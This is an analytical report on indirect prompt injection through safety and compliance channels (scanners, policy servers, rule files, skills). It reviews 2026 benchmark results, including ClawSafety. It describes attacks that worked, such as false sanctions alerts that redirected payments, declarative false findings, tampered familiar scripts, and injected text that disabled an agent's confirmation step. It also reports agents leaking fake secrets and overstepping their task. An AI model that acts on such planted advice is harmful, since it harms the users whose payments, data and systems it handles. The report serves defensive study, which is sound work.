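# Safety and compliance tools as a way to manipulate AI agents

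## How safety advice reaches an AI agent, and why it might be trusted more

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next action. Agents write and repair software, sort email, book travel and issue refunds, and they consult other programs about what is safe as they work. A coding agent may run a security scanner over a project, ask a company's policy service whether it may publish a file, look up guidance on storing passwords, or load a list of house rules before it starts. All of these give the agent safety advice, which here means any text it receives that is presented as describing what is secure, permitted or compliant.

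Developers add sources of safety advice to make agents more careful, but attackers can imitate these sources or tamper with them. If an agent acts on a warning more readily than on other text, anyone who can produce the warning can steer part of the agent's behaviour. Whether agents do trust warnings more has to be tested, and "trust" here covers several things.

### The agent loop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix the security problems in a small web project. The scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and permissions, passes the request to the model with a list of available tools. The model calls a scanner, and the scaffold runs it. The scanner checks the outside code packages the project relies on against a database of known flaws. It finds one flaw, in the installed version of a date-formatting package, which a later version fixes. The scaffold adds this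 finding to the conversation and runs the model again. The model then edits the file that lists the project's packages, calls the project's tests and, once they pass, writes the developer a short note.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle in general terms. The agent observes its environment, decides what to do next, executes the action and starts over. OpenAI (2025) explains the mechanics in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. A tool's response becomes a new message with the role "tool", and the model runs repeatedly until it generates a message that ends its turn.

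In the example, the developer never saw the scanner's finding and the agent had no second source to check it against, so the upgrade was correct only because the scanner was correct.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A well-written payroll program keeps its instructions separate from the data it processes, so a job title containing the word "stop" does not change what it does. Language models lack that separation. The scaffold joins the developer's request, the tool descriptions, the project's files and the scanner's finding into one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model generates its next step from the whole sequence. Role labels mark which parts came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to give those labels weight. But the labels are also just input, so a sentence inside a tool result can still affect the model just as an order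 from the user would.

Indirect prompt injection takes advantage of this. The attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read during a legitimate task, such as a web page, email, code comment or tool output. Kashyap and colleagues point out that the attacker needs no access to the user, the model or the machine it runs on. Controlling one resource that the agent is likely to open may be enough.

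*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a large public measurement of how often this works against well-known models. It reports the results of a red-teaming competition, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models across 41 scenarios. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, and the attack success rate, here the share of all attempts that succeeded, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

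Dziemian and colleagues treat those percentages as an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn, because participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But most scenarios counted an attack as a success only if the agent's final answer also hid what had happened, so the percentages leave out attacks that worked but that the final answer didn't hide. The models also date from 2025. The general pattern still carries over, which is that a given attempt usually fails but an attacker who can try many times usually succeeds at least once.

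### Four routes for safety advice

In the example, the advice reaches the agent through a scanner. The agent runs a program that inspects code, packages or settings and returns a list of findings. Each finding is a factual claim, often accompanied by a severity rating and a suggested repair.

A policy server is a service that determines whether an agent may take an action, such as sending a file outside the company or refunding a customer. In one design, the model receives the server's decision as text and is supposed to follow it. In the other, separate software receives the decision and blocks or permits the action regardless of what the model outputs.

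In a guideline lookup, the agent asks for recommended practice and receives written advice, such as how to validate user input or which library functions to avoid. Many lookups run through an MCP server, a program that offers agents tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Because guidelines are mostly general and not specific to the project, the agent and its user have little to check them against.

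Rule files and skills are mostly in place before an agent starts work. A rule file, such as CLAUDE.md or a Cursor rules file, is part of a code project, and the agent loads it as standing instructions. A skill is a packaged set of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a certain kind of task. Teams share both, so one set of rules that many projects load can shape the work of agents whose users have never opened it.

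### Authority, credibility and access

When people call a security tool "trusted", they may mean that it has authority, credibility or access. A text has authority if the agent treats it as an order, and credibility if the agent treats it as true. A tool has access if it holds credentials or runs code itself. An attacker can use any one of these without the others.

A false finding that a sound package is dangerous relies only on credibility and need not contain a command. The developer has asked the agent to fix security problems, and the agent removes the package because the finding has led it to treat the package as one of them. A defence that looks for commands hidden in tool output therefore has nothing to detect. A line in a rule file relies on authority, and it can direct how the agent writes all later code without stating any fact that someone could check. An attacker who exploits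 a tool's access doesn't need to persuade the agent. If someone tampers with a scanner that runs on a build server, the scanner can copy the passwords stored there before the agent reads its report.

The usual position of each route looks roughly like this, though individual products differ.

| Route | Authority | Credibility | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner output | Little of its own; a request to "fix the findings" lends it some | High, above all for a well-known scanner | Often high: the scanner runs as a program and may reach credentials |
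| Policy server, answer goes to the model | Considerable, since the agent asked for a ruling | High | Usually low |
| Policy server, other software enforces the answer | Not needed: the answer binds whatever the model does | Not needed | High: the answer opens or closes the tool |
| Guideline lookup | Some, since guidelines come as "use this, avoid that" | High | Low if it only returns text; higher if the server runs on the user's machine |
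| Rule file | High: the agent loads it as standing instructions | High | None of its own |
| Skill | High | High | High if it includes scripts |

An agent's permissions determine how much harm it can do when it trusts a false claim or follows a false order. Kashyap and colleagues compare this to the confused deputy, an old computer security problem in which someone without privileges tricks a privileged program into misusing its own. They cite a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot's agent mode, in which text in a source file or bug report led the agent to stop asking the user to confirm commands and then run a command the attacker had chosen. This was possible because the agent had permission to edit the settings that were supposed to restrain it. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes such attacks as requiring both a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a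 sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

Developers often leave an agent's sensitive actions unprotected without noticing. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values in each call against a fixed policy before carrying it out. An agent that may issue refunds can therefore send one to any account the model specifies, provided the request has the right format. This is also why the two kinds of policy server deserve separate rows. If a "no" prevents a refund only when the model follows it, the authorisation decision rests with the model, which is also the component that reads the attacker's text.

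### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank sources

Both companies publish rules on whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the sources are ranked because instructions from the company, developers and users can conflict.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. System rules come next, followed by developer instructions, user instructions, and guidelines, which context can override. Tool messages rank last, with "No Authority", as do quoted text, file attachments and the model's own earlier messages. A model should treat any instruction in these sources as information.

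This rule has an exception that is important for safety advice. A user or developer can implicitly delegate authority to a tool's output. When someone asks a coding agent to build a feature, OpenAI expects the agent to act in line with the project's AGENTS and README files and with relevant code comments. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an October 2025 clarification that relevant tool outputs may carry implicit authority where that fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The model has to judge how far the delegation extends. It should ignore instructions plainly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask before acting on any that might be intended but could do serious damage. An AGENTS file in the current project deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

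In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a user tells the model to carry out the security procedures on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has added directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. OpenAI writes that the model should stop and ask, because these steps contradict normal security practice. The user has delegated authority to the wiki, so the remaining protection is the model's own sense of what safety advice should look like. That works well when the planted text is crude, but less well when it resembles good advice.

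The current Model Spec, dated October 29, 2026, is organised around five values and keeps an updated chain of command. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the reorganisation by saying that more capable models need judgment for situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that this includes context from tools. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. The October 2025 rules on tool output are therefore probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI intends, though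 the details may have shifted. They do not describe what the models reliably do, and OpenAI itself cautions, in a statement quoted by KIberblick, that production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version) starts from people and organisations instead of message types. Claude has three kinds of principal, meaning parties whose instructions count: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and users. They receive trust in roughly that order, though Anthropic says it is not a strict hierarchy. Tool results, documents, search results and reports from other copies of Claude working on parts of the same task are all "conversational inputs". As at OpenAI, instructions inside any of these inputs count as information. Anthropic can also issue supplementary guidelines on matters such as cybersecurity requests and tool integrations.

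Anthropic is more explicit about credibility. Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be more sceptical of unreliable websites. A popular security scanner is a good example of such a tool. The rule is sensible, since an agent that doubted every compiler message would get little done. However, an agent can still believe a scanner's findings even when the rules give those findings no authority over it, so someone who has tampered with a respected scanner benefits from its reputation until evidence of a fault appears.

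In another passage, Anthropic tells Claude to be wary of messages that claim to come from an operator or from Anthropic but may come from the user. Claude can be "less wary" when the content asks it to be safer or more cautious. One example is a request not to swear, which Claude would honour from anyone. The passage does not cover tool output, and reading it as permission to obey any text labelled as security advice would stretch its meaning. Still, a preference for caution depends on the model's ability to tell a cautious request from one that merely sounds cautious. Removing a package or locking an account, for example, can seem prudent but do real damage.

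### Two hypotheses

There are decent reasons to expect agents to trust safety advice more than other text. Acting on that advice is often the agent's whole task. When a user asks an agent to fix whatever a scanner finds, the scanner's findings partly determine what the agent does next, and OpenAI's rules on implicit delegation recognise arrangements of this kind. Ignoring a warning also looks more reckless than ignoring a style suggestion. If developers have trained a model to avoid harm, that training favours following text that describes a harm and offers a remedy.

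Some measurements support this, though they concern payments and similar actions rather than safety advice. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a benchmark that presented the same unauthorised action to models in two ways, first as a crude injected request and then as a step the user's task required. The share of trials in which the model attempted the action rose from 28% to 100% for GLM-4.7 and from 3% to 46% for Mistral Large. Safety advice resembles the second framing because it already relates to the task. But for Latam-GPT, a Latin American model tested in Spanish, the rate fell from 24% to 4%. Mellafe Zuvic cautions that the model's limited ability and the test's formatting may account for some of that drop.

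A safety framing might instead make a model more suspicious. Developers train models to suspect instructions in tool output, and urgent messages that invoke security and demand immediate action are a familiar form of fraud that appears often in training text. The low rates in the competition suggest some kind of suspicion, and there too the harmful actions were related to what the agent was already doing. In the benchmark that Mellafe Zuvic summarises, flagship models attempted the task-framed action in 19% of trials on average, compared with 60% for the cheaper models that companies run in bulk, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted it. However, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted.

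Neither hypothesis follows from the published rules, and both could hold at once for different privileges. An agent might refuse every order in a scanner's report but believe every false finding in it. It would then look robust in an experiment that planted only orders and gullible in one that planted only false findings. To isolate the effect of the safety label, an experimenter has to present the same request once as safety advice and once as ordinary text, keeping its location and the agent's tools and permissions the same. If the safety version succeeds more often, agents are giving it extra trust. Without that comparison, a high success rate for safety advice shows only that the agent is open to injection, which the competition had already established for every model it tested.

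## False compliance alerts in the ClawSafety experiments

Agents that work through a person's inbox and project files see many security and compliance notices. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when some of those notices are false. They did not isolate the effect of the safety label, but they recorded which false claims failed, which succeeded and what they changed between the failed and successful attempts. This record helps in working out why an agent might act on a warning.

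### The test cases

ClawSafety, released in April 2026, is a benchmark for personal agents with wide access to their user's files and accounts. Its 120 scenarios cover software engineering, finance, healthcare administration, law, and DevOps (running servers and releasing software). In each of these five settings, eight scenarios plant hostile text in a skill file, eight in an email that seems to come from a colleague, and eight in a web page. The attacker controls only that channel and cannot alter the model, its system prompt, or the scaffold.

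Each agent works in a simulated office with 50 to 60 files, an inbox, chat logs and a few named colleagues, and has a 64-turn conversation with its user. For the first 45 turns it answers general questions and reads the files, and it encounters the planted text soon afterwards. In the remaining turns the user asks for release summaries, email drafts and checklists, which give the agent many chances to do what the attacker wants. That might be to include a secret in a document, change a configuration file, redirect a payment, send credentials to an outsider or delete files. All the secrets are fake, and nothing leaves the test environment.

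When Wei and colleagues cut the long conversation to ten turns in a sample of eight finance cases, the attack success rate fell from 77.5% to 50.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 95.0% to 75.0% for GPT-5.1. They think an agent that has learned a team's habits and procedures is more likely to follow instructions that seem to be part of them. If so, tests that show an agent one hostile message at the start of a task will understate the risk in long tasks.

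### Success by channel, model and scaffold

Wei and colleagues ran five models on OpenClaw, a scaffold for personal agents, and ran Sonnet 4.6 on two others, Nanobot and NemoClaw. They ran each scenario three times, for a total of 2,520 runs, and counted the majority result. The table gives the attack success rates they report.

| Model and scaffold | Skill | Email | Web page | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
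| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenClaw | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V3, OpenClaw | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |
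| Average | 69.4% | 60.5% | 38.4% | 56.1% |

The averages count Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model, three times. On OpenClaw alone, where each model counts once, the averages are 75.5% for skills, 60.5% for email and 43.0% for web pages. Every model on OpenClaw shows the same order, as one would expect if authority matters most.

On Nanobot, however, email attacks succeeded more often than skill attacks. This reversal may rest on very few cases. With 40 scenarios per channel and one majority result for each, every rate should be a multiple of 2.5%, but 33.3% is not. The Nanobot and NemoClaw rates all fit 24 scenarios per channel, although the total of 2,520 runs implies 40. If 24 is right, email succeeded in 15 scenarios and skills in 12. Still, other work also suggests that skills are not always the most dangerous channel. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), attempts to plant lasting changes in GPT-5.4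 on OpenClaw succeeded in 40.0% of cases through skills and in 66.7% to 76.7% through other files that the agent loads.

Attack success also depended on the kind of harm. Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that never forwarded credentials to an outsider or destroyed files, regardless of the attack channel. Attacks meant to leak data into ordinary documents succeeded in 65% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. An agent can therefore consistently refuse a few recognisable harms and still put a secret into a report its user requested. DevOps agents were nearly twice as exploitable as legal agents, and Wei and colleagues suggest that the language of attorney-client privilege protected the legal agents, while urgent compliance language offered no such protection.

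The researchers refined their attacks against the models, dropping designs that failed and keeping those that worked, so these figures don't show how likely a deceptive message is to succeed in ordinary use. The web attacks went through 23 versions and the email attacks through five generations. The rates in the red-teaming competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed were much lower, partly because they included failed attempts. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate even though the researchers did at least some of the refinement against it, so the selection probably doesn't explain its lead. Newer models have since replaced all five, and the rates should not be applied to them.

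### Wrong data and false warnings

The first 12 web designs all showed the agent wrong data. A dashboard, for example, might list account details that differed slightly from those in the agent's files. The researchers made the pages look more professional, made the differences smaller and added cover stories, such as an account migration, but none of the 12 designs succeeded on any model. The agents compared each page with their local files and preferred the files.

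The next three designs, which offered the agent code to "correct" its files, also failed. The researchers then hid the attack in a local program, and the outcome depended on the model. Those versions provide little evidence about whether agents believe web pages, because the false values no longer came from one.

The final version presented the agent's data as a compliance or security risk without changing it. In one finance scenario, a page that looked like a monitoring dashboard reported a sanctions hold on the account the agent was about to pay and offered a "verified" replacement. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had the correct account number, but it used the replacement without confirming the hold with anyone or checking who had verified the new account. Sonnet 4.6 resisted the sanctions alert regardless of its severity.

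Severe false warnings manipulated the agents, but minor advisories, moderate risk scores and suggestions for cheaper payment routes did not. When every dashboard showed an alert at once, the agents treated the pattern as suspicious and rejected all the alerts.

### Fear of consequences as an explanation

Wei and colleagues attribute the final version's success to fear of regulatory or security consequences rather than trust in the web page. In their account, the agent switches to the attacker's value to avoid a credential or account it now judges unsafe.

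That explanation still requires trust, because an agent cannot act to avoid a frozen account unless it believes the page's claim that the account is frozen. Fear could at most explain why the agent acts on that belief. The agents may have given web pages little credibility on questions their own files could answer and more on questions those files could not. For example, a file of account details shows the correct account number but not whether a regulator froze the account this morning.

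The failed cover stories count against this alternative. Local files could not easily disprove an account migration either, yet the migration pages did not work, which is some evidence that the threatened harm mattered. But the researchers changed several things between the early pages and the final one, including the styling, the severity and whether the agent's existing data was described as wrong or merely unsafe. They do not report a version that removed only the threat.

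The severity threshold is consistent with both fear and ordinary procedure. Companies stop payments to sanctioned accounts and replace exposed keys immediately, but can leave a minor advisory until the next round of maintenance. A model trained on many examples of that practice could respond to severe alerts and ignore mild ones without anything like fear. The failure of simultaneous alerts is harder to explain by fear alone, because more threats should add pressure. It suggests that the agents were also judging whether the warnings were plausible.

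*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested something close to the fear explanation in a different setting. An attacking model rewrote an email over up to 15 rounds, trying to make an email assistant send a reply when its user had asked it only to read and summarise messages. When the attacker could invent context, most often by forging an earlier message from the user, it succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. In another version, the attacker was told to rely on arguments, such as the harm that would follow if nobody replied, and not to invent quotes or prior agreement. Those attacks rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6.

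The argument-only version reached a 79.0% success rate against GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that figure with caution because the attacker did not reliably follow its rules, and some of its successes depended on claiming that the user had already agreed. Even so, the two models seem to differ in how strongly they respond to threatened harm. Giving Sonnet 4.6 a false belief about what the user had approved worked far better than warning it about consequences, which is consistent with its resistance to the sanctions alert.

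A direct test of fear would require looking inside the model, which researchers at Anthropic have shown is possible in principle. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words, including "afraid". They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion, recorded its activity as it processed the stories, and extracted the pattern distinctive to each emotion. The resulting measurements responded to meaning as well as vocabulary. For instance, they shifted when the researchers changed the painkiller dose in an otherwise identical message from safe to dangerous.

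Sofroniew and colleagues also artificially strengthened some of these patterns, which changed the model's behaviour, including its stated preferences. They stress that this does not imply the model feels anything. A researcher could apply the method to compliance alerts by measuring the "afraid" pattern while an agent reads a severe warning and a bland notice, then weakening the pattern to see whether the agent still switches accounts. Wei and colleagues found that severe claims worked better than mild ones, but they observed only the agents' inputs and outputs, so "fear" is a guess at the reason.

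### Orders and false findings

In three DevOps cases, an agent running Sonnet 4.6 read a false alert on a local compliance dashboard. Wei and colleagues used the same delivery method, official-looking styling and kind of target data for all three alerts, but varied the wording. Two alerts ordered the agent to change a record, while the third stated that a recorded value did not match the live system.

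After the first order, the agent checked four other sources. The workspace's database showed that the existing record was valid, nothing in the chat logs or emails supported the alert, and another part of the same page contradicted it. The agent left the database unchanged and told the user so. It answered the second order with a five-point rebuttal and called the text a prompt injection. But its warning quoted the attacker's value, so the researchers counted the case as a partial success for the attack.

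The false finding triggered none of these checks. The agent accepted it as a real compliance problem and, in an incident report addressed to a vice president, described it as something that had to be resolved before work could continue.

The agent's task helps explain the difference. Someone reviewing an incident is supposed to report mismatches, so an alert about a mismatch looks like material for the report. An order to change a record requires a new action, which gives the agent a reason to ask who wants the change and why. The agent refused to give the page authority in two cases but treated it as credible in the third.

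These three cases, all on one model, do not justify the ClawSafety project page's broad conclusion that declarative wording "bypasses all defenses". Besides their grammar, the alerts differed in the records they concerned, and the first contradicted a database entry that the agent could look up. The harms also differed, since repeating a false statement in a report is less serious than altering a database. A cleaner experiment would word the same false fact as an order and as a finding, give the agent the same means of checking both, and repeat the comparison across many facts and models.

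There is evidence that false findings do not always work. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites an experiment by Thornton in which planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. However, a code reviewer can judge the code directly without relying on the comments, whereas the agent in the third ClawSafety case was writing up findings from several sources.

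The same wording can also affect models differently. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) reports tests of a coding agent in which GPT-5.1 never carried out a direct injected order but carried out 58% of those that claimed false authority. With GPT-4.1, false authority never worked, while text that blended into the surrounding material succeeded 92% of the time. The models nearly always included cautionary wording in their responses, even when they did what the attacker wanted. Sonnet 4.6's rebuttal in the second ClawSafety case is therefore a good sign but not a safeguard, and the important question is whether the agent changed the record.

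Resistance to deception may also develop separately from resistance to injected instructions. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) injected instructions into scams that already relied on social engineering (the manipulation of trust). On one measure of vulnerability, GPT-6 rose from 16.9% to 42.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because the recognisable injections made it more cautious. Leaving out such instructions would not weaken an attack on a model like Opus 4.6 and might make it more effective.

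### Comparison and familiarity as checks

In the email cases, the agents protected themselves mainly by comparing claims with other sources. When a message from a trusted colleague announced new payment details, the agent found that its files all contradicted the message and flagged it as likely fraud. The attack succeeded only after the researchers made several documents in the workspace match the false details. The agent counted the documents that agreed but did not establish whether they were independent or who could have edited them. The same problem applies to security advice, since two scanners that draw on the same tampered database would agree and both be wrong.

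Agents also considered who was asking, but did not always favor the higher-ranking sender. A request for configuration data from the treasurer, who was directly involved in the payment, succeeded where a broader request from the chief financial officer failed. Because the treasurer's request was also more specific, rank alone may not explain the result. In another test, the researchers replaced colleagues' names with job titles throughout eight DevOps cases without changing the hostile content. The agent leaked all 40 fake secrets when the cases used names, but only 19 when they used job titles. Wei and colleagues infer that the agent was matching the sender's name to a known colleague and treating the match as proof of identity. Such a match is weak evidence, since anyone who knows the colleague's name can use it.

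Familiar files also received less scrutiny. In one case, the attacker had altered a script that was already in the workspace and was mentioned in meeting notes and compliance documents. Sonnet 4.6 ran it without rereading it. When an equivalent script arrived as a new file, the agent read it, followed its links to other code and refused to run it. The agent could evidently recognise the harmful code but did not check for it in a file whose name it already knew. Comparing the script with a trusted earlier copy would have revealed the change.

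This comparison covers only two cases on one model, but the same pattern occurs in supply-chain compromises, where a known tool keeps its name while its contents change. Security scanners are especially vulnerable to this because agents and people run them routinely and rarely inspect them first.

The models differed in what they detected after running a harmful script. In one case, the script silently changed a trusted configuration file. GPT-5.1 did not detect the change and used the attacker's values in its documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected that the values had changed but attributed this to a data-entry mistake and continued. Sonnet 4.6 also ran the script, but it checked the files afterwards, traced the change to the script and refused to use the new values.

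### Why NemoClaw's network rules did not stop the attacks

NemoClaw is NVIDIA's system for running agents inside a sandbox, an environment where other software restricts what they can do. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, it blocks every outgoing connection that is not on an approved list and restricts which files an agent can read and change. Attacks on Sonnet 4.6 still succeeded 45.8% of the time on NemoClaw, compared with 40.0% on OpenClaw. The samples are too small for this difference to suggest that NemoClaw made the agent less safe, but there is also no sign that it helped much.

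The likely reason is that most of the attacks did not need a forbidden connection. An agent stays within its permissions when it copies a false finding into an incident report or puts a secret into an email draft for a known colleague. NVIDIA itself warns that data can still leak through any approved destination. The network rules can stop an agent from contacting an attacker's server, but they cannot check whether a sanctions alert is genuine or whether an invoice names the right account.

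## Tests of where an instruction appears and what authority it claims

ClawSafety used different hostile text in its skill files, emails and web pages, so its ranking of the three channels mixes the effects of location and wording. Several groups separated these effects in 2026 by changing only the location or only the wording, though mostly with ordinary files and messages rather than security tools.

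### The same text in different places

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, built three test environments. In the coding environment, an agent works through the files of a software project. In the tool-use environment, it reads web pages, reviews, emails, calendar entries, shared documents and notes on bank transfers. In the office environment, it moves between GitHub (code), Slack (chat), Confluence (shared documentation) and Jira (work tickets). The researchers planted instructions for 24 harmful actions in 36 places across the three environments, changing only where the text appeared. Scripts then checked whether the agent had carried out the action.

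An attack can fail because the agent resists it or because the agent never opens the file. Guo and colleagues report a conditional attack success rate, which counts only the runs in which the agent read the planted text. If an agent opens a file in 50 of 100 runs and obeys the planted instruction in 20 of those, the ordinary rate is 20% and the conditional rate is 40%. The conditional rate is a better measure of how much the agent trusts what it reads, though the ordinary rate is closer to the risk in practice. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the project's main documentation files in under 5% of its runs, so an ordinary rate would have made those files look safe, but the model's conditional rate for them rests on very few cases.

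The clearest results come from GPT-5.4 in the coding environment. The researchers compared instructions placed in code and data files with instructions placed in a README file, which introduces a project, or a TODO file, which lists outstanding work. The table gives conditional rates for four of the seven harmful actions. The other three succeeded at most 2% of the time in any of these files. The last column is a simple average over all seven.

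| Where the agent read the text | List every project file | Add an insecure database query | Copy the system's account file | Write biased selection code | Average, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| README | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% | 26% |
| TODO | 61% | 59% | 0% | 4% | 18% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

On average, GPT-5.4 followed the instruction 2.6 times as often when it appeared in the two documentation files as when it appeared in code or data files. Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect, meaning that an agent behaves as if some regions of its environment deserve more trust than others. They inferred this from behaviour and did not measure anything inside the model.

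Almost all of the difference comes from two actions, listing the project's files and adding an insecure database query. The average over the other five is about 2% for documentation and 3% for code and data. Biased code was more likely when the instruction was in a code file. One plausible explanation is that putting a request in a README makes it more convincing when it is the sort of request a README might contain. Listing files and adding a query function look like routine development work, but deleting the system's account file does not.

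Agents have good reason to follow such files. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), a study of private data leaks caused by instructions in project documentation, describes this trust as part of agents' design, which developers could not restrict without making agents work less well. Agents may trust security tools in a similar way. A scanner's report might make an agent more likely to upgrade a package or change a setting, but no more likely to email a password file to a stranger.

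The study offers only indirect evidence that agents give safety advice extra trust, because none of the 36 places it tested was a scanner, a policy server or a guideline service. The closest result comes from a reference test outside the 36, in which the researchers put the same text into a tool description, which explains what a tool does to the model. GPT-5.4 then carried out six of the seven harmful actions between 67% and 100% of the time. A security tool that reaches an agent through an MCP server comes with its own description, so its provider may influence the agent more through that description than through the tool's later reports.

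Other benchmarks do little to fill the gap. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, classify attacks partly by whether a system's own policy marks the source as trusted. The same sentence might arrive in an email from outside a company or from a colleague whose messages the system trusts, and a defence that restricts only untrusted sources would miss the second. They found that AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark on which Guo and colleagues based their tool-use tasks, does not specify whether the content carrying the attack is trusted. Neither does the benchmark from the red-teaming competition. They describe only one of the nine benchmarks they examined, DualView, as explicitly focused on this question.

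### Ignored instructions and other explanations

When GPT-5.4 read a planted instruction in the tool-use environment and the attack failed, the model had ignored the instruction in 66.8% of cases and explicitly refused or flagged it in 33.2%. GPT-4o, an older model, ignored it in 81.3% of failed cases, refused in 0.7%, and tried to do what the attacker wanted but failed in the remaining 18.0%.

An agent that ignores an attack gives its user no warning, so the hostile text stays in place for the next agent that reads it. The agent may also have ignored the text only because the text was irrelevant to its task. If so, it would probably be less likely to ignore an attack written as safety advice, which is usually relevant.

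Guo and colleagues checked whether something other than the location could explain the differences. In one office task, they tested all 24 orders in which the agent could read the four applications, using 1,440 runs. Success ranged from 3.5% to 6.8% depending on how early the agent read the planted text, and from 1.4% in Jira to 6.9% in Slack depending on the application. The order mattered less than the application, although neither mattered much at such low rates. File length had no clear effect. Position within a document sometimes mattered. In the tool-use environment, GPT-4o followed 51.2% of instructions at the end of a text and 39.5% of those at the beginning.

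Task length also made a difference. GPT-5.4 followed 23.8% of planted instructions when it had one coding job and 10.7% when it had four or five. In ClawSafety, however, shortening the conversation made attacks less successful. The two experiments removed different things. Guo and colleagues removed other work that competed for the agent's attention, while Wei and colleagues removed turns in which the agent became familiar with a team and its procedures. Together, the results don't support a simple rule that longer tasks are riskier.

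The most effective places for an attack also varied by model. GPT-4o was most susceptible to text in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to text in shared documents and calendars. GPT-5.4 could not reliably predict the weak points. When the researchers asked it to choose where to place an attack in the tool-use environment, its first choice succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 53% for a fixed ranking based on earlier results. To find out how much an agent relies on its scanner's output, a developer will have to test the two together.

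*METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found a less consistent effect of position. It compared attacks placed in text that an agent needed for its task, such as a bill it had to pay, with attacks in text it came across incidentally, such as an unrelated email in the same inbox. Average success rates were similar, and which position was more dangerous depended on the defence in use. But the study allowed different harmful goals in the two positions, so it did not hold the instruction fixed while changing its position. The result does not contradict the README result, but it is a reason not to treat relevance to the task as a complete explanation.

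### Claims of authority and urgency

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) varied the wording of a planted instruction but not where it appeared. Rashidi gave a GPT-4o-mini agent 20 tasks involving calendars, email, files, permissions and deletions. Each time, the first tool the agent was expected to call returned the instruction along with its normal output. One version presented the instruction as something like a system update, an administrator's override or a compliance requirement. A neutral version asked for the same action without giving a reason.

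The authority version succeeded in 12 of 20 trials (60%) and the neutral version in 5 of 20 (25%). If the wording made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 5.4% of the time (p = 0.054), just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Rashidi calculates that an experiment would need about 28 trials per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. The result is suggestive, but it comes from one small, old model.

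The results for two other versions make it less clear that the claim of authority itself made the difference. An instruction presented as helpful to the user succeeded in 55% of trials, and one that assigned the agent a new role succeeded in 75%. GPT-4o-mini may have been more likely to follow an instruction with almost any framing than a bare request. Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out the authority version, but it saw the instruction in only 11 of the 20 trials because it did not call any tool in the other 9.

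*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports a much larger comparison of attempts to make assistants store an attacker's text in their long-term memory. Its 1,800 cases covered three models, five wordings and four ways of formatting the text. Urgent wording succeeded in 97.5% of cases on GPT-5.4, 94.2% on Kimi K2.6 and 14.2% on Claude Haiku 4.5. A plain note succeeded in 2.5%, 4.2% and 0% of cases, respectively.

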